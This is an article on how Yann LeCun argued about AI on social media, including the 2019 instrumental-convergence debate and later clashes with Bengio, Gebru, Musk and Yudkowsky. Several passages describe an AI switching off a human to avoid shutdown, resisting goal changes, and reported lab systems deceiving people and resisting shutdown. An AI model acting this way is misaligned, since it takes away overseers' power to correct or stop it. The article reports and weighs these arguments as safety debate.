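# Yann LeCun on Facebook, X, Threads and LinkedIn

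## What did LeCun use Facebook for?

Yann LeCun, born in 1960, is a French-American computer scientist and a professor at New York University. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s he led the development of convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise images from examples. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In December 2013 he joined Facebook to run its new AI research lab. He later became the company's chief AI scientist, and left at the end of 2025 to start his own firm, AMI Labs.

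LeCun often posts that people exaggerate existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he still held this view about extinction in October 2026. He also often posts that governments should protect open-source AI, his usual phrase for models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Business Insider reported that in 2023 he worried that rules aimed at extinction risk might destroy the community that builds on such models.

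He has argued for these views on Facebook, X, Threads and LinkedIn. Facebook and Threads belong to Meta, his employer at the time, which was called Facebook until 2021.

| Network | Owner | Length of a post | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Meta | About 63,000 characters | Friends and followers, who comment underneath |
| X (Twitter until July 2023) | Elon Musk, since October 2022 | 140 characters until late 2017, then 280; far more for paying users since 2023 | The general public, journalists included; strangers reply and repost |
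| Threads (since July 2023) | Meta | 500 characters at launch | The general public, drawn largely from Instagram |
| LinkedIn | Microsoft | 3,000 characters | Colleagues, employers and business contacts |

In the 2010s, Facebook's main advantage for LeCun was that it allowed long posts. He could write an essay, and the researchers he disagreed with could reply at the same length directly below it.

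### Essays and replies, 2016 to 2020

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A post on the technology site Slashdot concluded that "true AI" needed no further big breakthroughs. LeCun called that "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", in a post quoted in Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*. He compared intelligence to a cake. The cake itself was unsupervised learning, in which a system finds structure in unlabelled data. Supervised learning, from labelled examples, was the icing, and reinforcement learning, from trial, error and reward, was the cherry. He argued that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, but not the cake.

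LeCun's argument does not seem to have come from resentment of DeepMind's success, though Facebook's own Go program had yet to beat a professional. He had made the same argument before the match, and his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, congratulated DeepMind on a "historic milestone". The cake comparison has held up in one respect, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, get most of their ability from predicting unlabelled text. LeCun does not accept, however, that LLMs are the way to reach human-level AI.

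His best-known essay of the period came in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, had used an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to compare the field to alchemy because its methods worked but often nobody could explain why. Rahimi wanted the systems that govern healthcare and public debate to rest on firmer knowledge, as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) recounts. LeCun replied on Facebook the next day with *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that engineering usually comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before the theory of optics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because it had led machine-learning researchers to drop neural networks for more than ten years. No theorem guaranteed that training would find a good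 solution, although in practice it often did. He said that if Rahimi disliked the state of the theory, he should work on it.

Rahimi replied about six hours later, in a gentler tone. In his *Response to Yann LeCun* he granted that alchemical methods speed the field up, but said they cause trouble in teaching, because newcomers see whole models that work as if by magic. He asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would pass on what experts like LeCun knew by intuition. LeCun agreed that simple theorems were good, but doubted that neural networks would always yield them, just as physics has no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. Benjamin Recht, who had prepared the speech with Rahimi, added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had not meant the word as an insult. Over a few long messages, a quarrel about manners became a narrower disagreement about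 what kind of theory to expect, helped by the room to write at length and by Rahimi's willingness to let the insult pass.

On 5 January 2018 LeCun declared the death of the phrase "deep learning", the usual name for work with many-layered neural networks. "Vive Differentiable Programming!" he wrote in *Differentiable Programming*, admitting that this was little more than a rebranding. The new name described how people had begun to write software. They assembled blocks of code containing adjustable numbers, then used an algorithm to adjust those numbers, example by example, to reduce the error. Some of the newer networks contained loops and conditions and changed shape with each input, so they looked much like ordinary programs, except that they could learn. He ended by warning that this would not be enough for "true" AI.

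According to Synced's *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had already used the phrase on Twitter that week, in a series of at least ten tweets defending deep learning against the psychologist Gary Marcus, and LeCun had backed him. On Facebook, LeCun had the space to explain what the phrase meant.

In October 2020, LeCun wrote in a post quoted in Futurism's *Fatal Error* that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. He called GPT-3 "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation, and compared scaling up language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". He cited a trial by Nabla, a medical technology firm that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded. The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'*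 (2020) reports that GPT-3 could find information in long documents and handle simple appointment booking, but it overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline, made basic errors of diagnosis and gave reckless mental-health advice.

Nabla's trial was good evidence that GPT-3 was unfit for medicine, a use OpenAI itself had warned against. It could not show how capable larger models would become, and LeCun's only argument on that point was his analogy. He has since come to see LLMs as more useful. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help". At the VivaTech fair in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he described LLMs as superhuman at translation and some coding, but still denied that they offer a path to human-level intelligence.

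### The coffee robot, 2019

The fullest surviving record of LeCun arguing on Facebook dates from the end of September 2019. On 26 September, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the evolution of primates, and that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. LeCun announced the article on Twitter and Facebook in nearly the same words. Several well-known researchers argued under the Facebook post, and Ben Pace copied their comments to the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

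Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A commenter named Elliot Olds raised it first, complaining that LeCun had never addressed it directly. Then Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, offered a counterexample. He set it in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent picks actions that each change the state of the world with some probability, and tries to maximize its reward. The robot in the example gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

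Suppose the coffee is worth *r* and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. A robot that leaves the human alone can expect (1 − *p*)*r*. If pressing the button has no penalty, a robot that presses it can expect *r*, which is more whenever *p* is above zero. The robot needs no fear or ambition to reach this answer, and Russell thought this refuted the article.

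Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five. Once the coffee arrives, the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Competent designers would also keep a way of adding new terms to the goal when the machine misbehaved. Any machine remains open to physical attack, as a person is to a virus. Finally, a second machine built solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He understood the argument, he added, but thought it relevant only to a "fantasy world" of brilliant engineers who set moronic goals. (He was also annoyed that Russell, in a Vanity Fair interview, had in his view called him stupid.)

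LeCun wanted to penalize the robot for harming a human. If the penalty, *c*, is greater than *pr*, the robot leaves the human alone. Zador argued instead that attacking people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because it would invite retaliation. Russell answered, correctly, that this changed his example rather than refuting it. But the example shows only what happens when the designers leave out the penalty. The best part of the thread was about the separate question of whether real designers would do so.

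LeCun compared leaving out the safeguard to building a car without brakes, which would be dangerous but which he thought nobody would do. Richard Mallah, a safety researcher, replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into a goal, and that commercial pressure would push companies to deploy AI before they had got it right. LeCun then pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, when the bad effects became clear. Russell took this as proof of his own case, because capable engineers had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they emerged. The episode partly supports both men, since Facebook did make the mistake and then fixed it. But Russell feared a machine that could resist correction, which Facebook's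 ranking software had no means of doing.

The weakest point in LeCun's plan to add terms later is that a machine pursuing its present goal has the same reason to block a change to that goal as to block the off switch. Bengio came close to this objection when he suggested that systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to set their goals. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those goals. Bengio replied that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that much research remained to be done.

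Bengio, who mediated for most of the thread, wrote in summary that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. LeCun thought the discussion was premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, and that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design.

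Near the end, he said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's goals and must do so when harm appears. He still disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad goal nobody could change. In the last comment in the transcript, Bengio wrote that as agents grow more powerful, they find gaps in their rules more easily and each mistake does more harm, which leaves society little time to react.

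Readers on LessWrong valued having a record of the debate more than they valued Facebook as a place to hold it. One called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have found this one without Pace's copy. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written later for the same community, expresses doubt that anyone significantly changed their mind. That seems fair about the two camps, though the thread did get LeCun to answer an objection that Olds had never seen him address.

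### Later arguments with Bengio

Bengio moved closer to Russell's position in the following years. In October 2023 LeCun used Facebook to urge the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers who, like him, did not believe in extinction threats and trusted people to make AI reliable to speak up. The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, and this time Bengio opposed him. Bengio argued that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI systems that were safe, and that releasing them openly was like handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, whereas weapons are meant to harm. He also thought plenty of money was already going into safety. Jason Eisner, a Johns Hopkins professor who also worked at Microsoft, sided with Bengio on the weapons comparison.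 Bengio concluded that restricting access could reduce the harm even if nothing could eliminate it.

LeCun's distinction about purpose does not address Bengio's worry about misuse, which does not depend on what the designers intended. A comment thread among one person's followers also cannot show what the majority thinks.

Their next disagreement dated back to 2019. On 18 February 2026, at a research symposium of the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio described laboratory experiments in which advanced AI systems had tried to resist shutdown and had deceived people to achieve their goals, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). As a remedy, he proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would understand and predict the world without having goals of its own. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he had compared the idea to the laws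 of physics, which have no preference about outcomes.

LeCun disagreed "with the whole premise". *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog entry by AI Artist in Process, reproduces his post and credits him but does not name the network. It is therefore weaker evidence that he still argued on Facebook than the 2023 thread is. He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are unsafe, but for the opposite reason, which was that they have no objectives and merely imitate the people whose text they learned from. He wanted machines that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within safety limits built into their design. He had earlier told TIME that writing such limits was less difficult than people claimed, because it resembled writing laws for humans.

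Most of this restates LeCun's position from the coffee-robot thread, but he has reversed one part of it. In 2019 he found it reassuring that AI systems learn from an objective in training and then act without regard to it, because that left them no way to depart from their original behaviour. By 2026 he was calling LLMs unsafe because they have no objective when they run. Mallah's complaint about the number of caveats applies even more strongly to the new proposal, because a machine that must fulfil its goal will do so even if the goal is badly written.

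The claim that AI systems are not autonomous has not lasted either. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Fortune asked LeCun in October 2026 about recent cases of AI agents going rogue, he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run software they do not yet trust. That explains how an agent could get out, but not why it might try, which is what Russell's example was about.

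## How did Twitter become his main place for argument?

By late 2022, when Meta's Galactica model failed in public and OpenAI released ChatGPT, LeCun had already fought one of the best-known quarrels in AI on Twitter, left the site because of it and come back. A common account wrongly dates his serious use of Twitter to late 2022. When he left, in June 2020, Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* described him as a researcher who often aired his political views on social media and had feuded publicly with colleagues.

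### PULSE and the farewell, June 2020

PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns a blurred photo of a face into a sharp one. It searches the output of a face generator called StyleGAN for a realistic face that, when shrunk, matches the blurred photo. Many different faces pass that test, so the program cannot recover the detail that the blurred photo has lost. On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

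Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI. LeCun replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that the generator had learned from photos of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote. She and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown that commercial facial recognition software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In a conference tutorial that month, she complained that researchers had learned to diversify their datasets but treated that as all of ethics. She wanted them to ask who benefits from a system and who suffers from it. Gebru was writing during the worldwide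 protests against racism, and she pointed out that LeCun's own conference, ICLR, had just hosted the sociologist Ruha Benjamin on the same theme.

Other researchers made technical arguments against him, which Andrey Kurenkov collected in The Gradient (2020). Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, wrote that some systems are biased whatever the data, and that others amplify a small bias in the data. A program that always picks the most typical face, for example, could turn a 70% majority in its training photos into nearly 100% of its results. LeCun answered that this mattered less than it used to. Engineers once designed by hand the features a system looked for and built their own biases into them, he said, but modern networks learn features from raw images, which leaves data as the main source of bias. He suggested showing the network each category of person equally often during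 training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that this was an algorithmic choice too.

LeCun's Senegal example also helps his critics. If new photos would make everyone look African, the program would still give everybody the features of the majority, and the error would only move to a different minority.

His explanation of where PULSE's white faces came from was better supported. The Duke team revised its paper during the dispute to report that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than faces of people of color. The revised paper cited a study by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of generated faces were white, 13.8% Asian and 10.1% Black. The team also added a model card, a summary of how well a model works for different groups of people. Gebru had helped introduce that format in 2019.

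On 22 June LeCun posted a thread of 17 tweets. He wrote that he would have used the word "only" if he had meant that data was the only cause of bias. He listed five sources: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people deploy the system. In doing so he accepted most of what his critics had said about machine learning in general. But he ended by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion and telling people not to assume bad intent, and Gebru replied that she had better things to do.

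The philosopher Shannon Vallor objected that LeCun had given a Black woman scholar a 17-tweet lecture, asked her no questions and told her to control her emotions. He said the thread was "obviously not just for Timnit" but for readers who knew less than she did. Several people praised his patience, and one told him he was clearly arguing in good faith. He may well have been, but he had posted an explanation meant for the public as a reply to an expert, and he had not engaged with her research.

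Another short tweet made things worse. Asked whether researchers should choose their data more carefully, LeCun answered, "Not so much ML researchers but ML engineers", arguing that bias does more harm in a product than in a paper. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, could not understand how the head of an industry lab could overlook the role of research in setting norms for engineers. LeCun told The Verge that he had never "said or even hinted" that research had no such role. He had not written that, but the tweet was so brief that Raji's reading was natural.

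On Thursday 25 June the quarrel spread to Facebook, where, according to VentureBeat, LeCun championed the views of an anonymous Twitter user who thought social justice movements were damaging people's ability to debate. Later that day he tweeted that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry "that the way I communicated here became the story". Gebru replied that this did not own up to what he had done, and that his manner had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". She was right about the wording, which expressed regret for the attention but not for his conduct. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, also apologised.

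By then the exchange had drawn thousands of likes, comments and retweets, and Synced judged that far too many participants were simply attacking one side or the other. The alchemy dispute on Facebook had calmed down over a few long messages, but on Twitter he was answering dozens of strangers at once, and each answer gave them more to quote. On Sunday 28 June he asked everyone to stop attacking each other, and especially Gebru and his other critics, and signed off with "Farewell everyone."

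### Back by March 2021

He stayed away for less than nine months. The exact date of his return is uncertain, but on 11 March 2021 he was on Twitter announcing new Facebook research on fairness and spent hours arguing about an article published that day.

Karen Hao wrote the article, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, for MIT Technology Review. She argued that the company's leaders had repeatedly weakened or halted efforts against misinformation because those efforts would have slowed growth. She wrote that they had instead steered their responsible-AI team towards work on bias because it helped ward off regulation. LeCun told her that the piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent", and added, "What happened to you?"

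He made two substantive arguments, which The Next Web (2021) quotes at length. He first argued that political polarization had grown in America before Facebook existed and had fallen in many other countries where people use Facebook just as much, so he blamed cable news and talk radio. That is a fair reason to doubt that Facebook causes polarization everywhere, but Facebook may still have made it worse in America. His second argument concerned Myanmar, where the government had spread hateful disinformation against the Rohingya minority. He said Facebook had removed fake accounts, hired Burmese-speaking moderators, built a Burmese-English translation system for the other moderators and developed software to detect hate speech, but he conceded that it had not acted quickly enough "to prevent some bad things from happening". This showed that moderation was hard and that Facebook had worked at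 it, but did not refute Hao's claim that executives had blocked other work for the sake of growth.

The Next Web found it odd that Facebook's own chief AI scientist had not made his case on Facebook. But Hao and her readers were on Twitter. She replied there, explaining that Facebook had shown her the fairness research early and timed its release to coincide with her article, hoping the two would complement each other.

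LeCun had more than 3,000 tweets by about 2021, which also counts against a late start. Around then, Boris Dayma published *jeremyphoward-karpathy-ylecun*, a program that imitated the tweets of three AI researchers. Dayma had downloaded 3,249 tweets from LeCun's account, 940 of them retweets. He had almost the same number from each of the other two accounts, so the figure probably reflects a download limit, and LeCun's real total was probably higher. The period these tweets cover is unknown, so they don't show how often LeCun was posting.

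### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022 Meta put online a demo of Galactica, an LLM for scientists trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. LeCun tweeted that anyone who typed a text would get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Within hours scientists were sharing its mistakes, which included made-up papers attributed to real authors and a wiki article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down on 17 November. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

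He also made better arguments. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that he called Galactica a demo, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant, which makes driving easier without replacing the driver. These arguments were less convincing because he had promised two days earlier that Galactica would produce a complete paper. Journalists remembered the sarcastic tweet instead. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* printed it below Meta's official statement, which thanked people for their feedback, and VentureBeat quoted it again a year later.

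LeCun also linked approvingly to a tweet that blamed Gary Marcus, Galactica's most persistent critic, for the loss of a useful demo. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022) that Meta had made the decision, not Marcus, and that people who do not want criticism of their work should not make it public. Gelman liked the demo and wanted Meta to put it back. He also allowed that anybody can have a bad day. (LeCun turned up in the comments, where the two of them ended up discussing drones with machine guns.)

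His colleagues were more willing to share the blame. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had "probably misjudged" what people would expect. She said it withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled into relying on it. Willison (2023) quotes a member of the eight-person Galactica team, who said they were overstretched, released the model without checks and "should have known better".

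LeCun continued to complain about how Galactica had been received. When somebody asked him in February 2023 why researchers had to fill in a form to use Llama, Meta's next language model, he answered that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. In August 2024, according to *Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024), he named Marcus, the software engineer Grady Booch and the computer scientist Michael Black as the people who had killed Galactica. He argued that ChatGPT had come out two weeks after Galactica and that LLMs had helped scientific publishing instead of destroying it.

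ChatGPT also generated confident-sounding falsehoods, and its success suggests that the public could tolerate a flawed model. But Black's main worry was that Galactica would produce papers that sounded authoritative but were wrong, and scientific publishing could survive and still contain many of them.

ChatGPT also changed what LeCun argued about. Journalists and politicians now wanted to know what LLMs could do and whether they were dangerous, and he had firm views on both. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he was tweeting so much about the limits of LLMs that Marcus could assemble a mock interview, *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, almost entirely from what LeCun had written in one morning.

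The best figures for how often he posted come from a year later. A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, collected 406 of his posts in a dataset called *Yann_LeCun_Tweets*. The posts are undated, but the oldest mention a Halloween newsletter and the US president's executive order on AI, both from the end of October 2023, and the newest discuss a reorganisation at Meta in January 2024. That works out to about 34 posts a week, or nearly five a day. He was therefore posting heavily by late 2023, but it is unclear how much he had sped up because no comparable rate exists for the years before ChatGPT.

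| Subject of the post | Likes |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will come, but it will stay under human control and will not kill us | 6,300 |
| President Macron has made him a knight of the Legion of Honour | 5,500 |
| Researchers have used deep learning to discover a new family of antibiotics | 4,900 |
| Where AI would be if industry labs had kept their research closed | 3,000 |
| Regulating foundation models in the EU's AI Act is a bad idea | 1,100 |
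| "Debunking LLM doomerism" | 199 |
| A new paper on learning to solve differential equations | 32 |

These counts, from Hugging Face's preview of the data, show that his arguments about AI's future could reach a far larger audience than his technical work. But not every controversial post did well, and his "doomerism" post got just 199 likes. Some counts are missing, many posts are cut off partway, and the dataset has no description of how its compiler chose them. Likes also come mostly from people who already agree, so they are weak evidence of whether he changed anyone's mind.

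After Twitter became X, Geoffrey Hinton asked LeCun there whether LLMs understand what they say, and LeCun reposted his answer for all his followers. He shared a reply by Cédric O, a former French minister, to the physicist Max Tegmark in a quarrel over the EU's AI Act. He praised the French, German and Italian governments for defending open-source models in the negotiations on that law, and quoted the United Arab Emirates' AI minister on the dangers of regulating too early. He had mostly argued with other researchers on Facebook, but on X he could answer a rival scientist and comment on a law in the same afternoon, with reporters reading. X also let paying users write long posts by then, so for them Facebook no longer had an advantage in length.

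### Elon Musk, May 2024

LeCun and Musk, the owner of X, had disagreed in public before. In 2017, according to Benzinga's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun Reflects*, LeCun urged Musk to distance himself from President Trump. Their biggest clash began on 27 May 2024, a public holiday in the United States. Musk's AI company, xAI, had just raised $6 billion, and he was inviting people who cared about "the pursuit of truth" to work there.

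LeCun replied with a mock job advertisement for xAI (Gizmodo, 2024). He wrote that people should join if they could stand a boss who said their work would be finished next year, who also said it would kill everyone and must stop, and who claimed to want the truth while spreading "crazy-ass conspiracy theories on his own social platform". When another user called this unprofessional, LeCun said he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellites, but added, "I very much dislike his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype."

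Musk then asked, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?" LeCun replied, "Over 80 technical papers published since January 2022. What about you?" Musk said that was nothing and that LeCun was going soft. Business Today's *I very much dislike his vengeful politics* (2024) gives LeCun's reply as "Now you're acting as if you were my boss." Musk also said that LeCun was "just following orders" at Meta, and LeCun told him that he, Musk, did not understand how research works.

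Eighty papers in 29 months is nearly three a month. Senior scientists put their names to work that students and colleagues carry out, so the total is better evidence of an active research group than of what LeCun did himself. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Elon Musk 1, Yann LeCun 1, Humanity* went further, too harshly, and said that anyone who claimed so many papers had probably written none of them. The total was still a good answer to Musk, who had implied that LeCun no longer did science at all. Marcus doubted that either man was making real progress, since both of their companies were mostly building bigger LLMs.

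LeCun called the exchange "holiday fun", but on Sunday 2 June he posted a longer criticism of Musk on X and LinkedIn. According to Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over blatantly false predictions* (2024), he objected to Musk's secrecy about new technology, his "blatantly false" predictions and his use of X to spread "dangerous political opinions" and conspiracy theories. The charge about predictions had good support, because Musk had been saying for years that Tesla's robotaxis would arrive soon, as Xataka On's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War* points out, and the deadlines had kept slipping.

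The charge of secrecy was weaker, because xAI had released the model behind its chatbot, Grok, in March. Musk could have pointed to that release. Entrepreneur's *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash* reports that he instead posted a meme making fun of LeCun's posts, and the next day wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time".

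## How does he argue, and does it work?

LeCun's posts against Musk were ruder than most of his others, but he argues the same way in all his public writing. He states disputed claims flatly, sets out technical points in lists, compares machines with pets and toddlers, and jokes at his opponents' expense. He also accuses them of wanting rules that would give a few companies control of the industry.

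### Certainty, cats and jokes

In November 2023 LeCun wrote that there "isn't a shred of evidence that AI poses a paradigmatic shift in safety", and blamed science fiction for the fear. He was sharing a post that used the same words but ended the sentence with "that requires new regulation". Both posts are in the Hugging Face collection. By leaving out that ending, he turned an opinion about policy into a much broader claim about the evidence. He was more careful in another post around the same time, where he called it an important question whether LLMs had given anyone harmful knowledge that was not already on the open web, and answered, "No clear evidence so far." The careful post got 341 likes and the categorical one 893, though two posts are too few to show that certainty attracts more likes.

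His lists are easier to assess, because a reader can take each item separately. In a February 2023 list about LLMs, he claimed, among other things, that they do not plan or reason. He also uses lists for ridicule. That November he posted a recipe for a pundit's career, which starts with picking any difficult technology and then complaining that current approaches are "hitting a wall". Gary Marcus, whom he did not name, had published a well-known article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

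LeCun's favourite comparison is between AI and cats. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and said that people urgently needed to figure out how to control it. LeCun replied on X that people did not yet have even "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outthink a house cat. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* (2024), he chose cats because they have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning.

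LeCun's comparison with cats explains well why household robots are so hard to build. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a program can break into a computer network without any of a cat's physical skills. The argument also leaves out how long the control problem might take to solve. If that takes longer than building the machine, people who wait for a design will start too late.

In longer formats, he supports such comparisons with numbers. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a person would need 170,000 years to read the text used to train an LLM, yet a four-year-old has already taken in far more data through the eyes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, by a critic who found him articulate and thoughtful in the interview, checks the arithmetic. Four years of 16-hour days, at 20 million bytes a second, come to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes.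 A different estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries would cut that total to a tenth. Much of what the eye sends also barely changes from one moment to the next, so the byte count exaggerates how much there is to learn from it.

In July 2026 he posted that the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence) was "nonsense". He objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too. He has also said that machines will eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, though the post sounds like a claim that they will never match people.

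His jokes can undercut his appeals for calm. In autumn 2023 he asked for discussions of AI safety to be "rational and based on science", much as he had asked Gebru in 2020. Soon afterwards he shared a mock psychological guide to "AI alarmists", which called Bengio a hopelessly naive idealist and Hinton an ultra-leftist. "I have a terrible confession to make: I giggled," he wrote, according to Hugging Face. The post got about 1,000 likes. Earlier that autumn, his reminder that people can disagree about important things and remain good friends got 9,000.

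### The charge of regulatory capture

On 29 October 2023, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, LeCun argued with Max Tegmark on X. In a post that DailyAI reproduces, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. LeCun said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. If they succeeded, he warned, governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence, and a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees.

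Hassabis answered two days later. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He worried about present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors and, in the longer term, whether people could control AGI. He wanted to discuss rules early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This was a reasonable defence of his motives, but it did not address LeCun's prediction about who would end up in control.

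LeCun wavered about his opponents' motives. He posted that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that the others were. Within days, he wrote that he knew Hassabis, "at least", was sincere. His argument didn't depend on accusing anyone of lying, since a sincere person can lobby for rules that happen to protect his own company.

Meta also had an interest in the outcome, because it was one of the largest companies releasing open models and the rules LeCun feared would have hurt its strategy. He did not hide this, and listed Meta alongside Mistral, Hugging Face and IBM on the open side of the dispute. Some critics, borrowing a line from the novelist Upton Sinclair, suggested that LeCun could not see the danger because Meta was paying him not to. That explanation looks weaker now that he has left Meta and kept the same views, although his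 new company also benefits if people doubt LLMs.

He made the charge again in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". But Anthropic's motives could not show whether the attack had happened. LeCun could have made the better argument that Claude is a closed model, so the incident was no reason to restrict open ones in particular.

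His prediction about the effects of regulation has held up better than his accusations. By July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were all publicly backing regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. That would be true even if all three men were sincere.

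### Yudkowsky, April 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. He and LeCun argued on Twitter in April 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, copied the exchange into *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023).

LeCun complained that Yudkowsky's warnings were making young people depressed, and likened them to scaremongering about an asteroid. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun worked for Facebook, which had contributed to "a *lot* of cases of teenage depression", though he added that this would not excuse his own conduct. Neither remark bears on whether AI is dangerous. People would want to know about a real asteroid, so LeCun was assuming that the danger from AI wasn't real, which was the point in dispute.

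He then argued that society could control AI through law, much as it already controls corporations, which are more powerful than any one person. Yudkowsky answered that people "scale very poorly" when they think together. He doubted that all of Meta's employees combined were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann, and pointed out that Garry Kasparov had once beaten a huge team of chess players led by four grandmasters. If Yudkowsky is right, a corporation is a bad model for a mind much smarter than ours.

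One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that in most work, as in an army, more people can do more things, whereas in chess a side gets only one move at a time. Another reader replied that extra people are little help in finding loopholes in the law, which is the skill that would matter most in a deceptive AI. Mowshowitz brought up the East India Company, a corporation that acquired armies and took over a large part of the world. LeCun's comparison did not answer Yudkowsky's point about scale.

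LeCun also called a sudden leap to superhuman AI "utterly impossible". He wrote that the worst outcome was that engineers would fail to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". A reader of the transcript pointed out that LeCun and Yudkowsky's real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. They talked past each other because LeCun assumed that designs would improve gradually, with time to withdraw the bad ones, while Yudkowsky assumed that the first superhuman system would leave nobody time for a second attempt.

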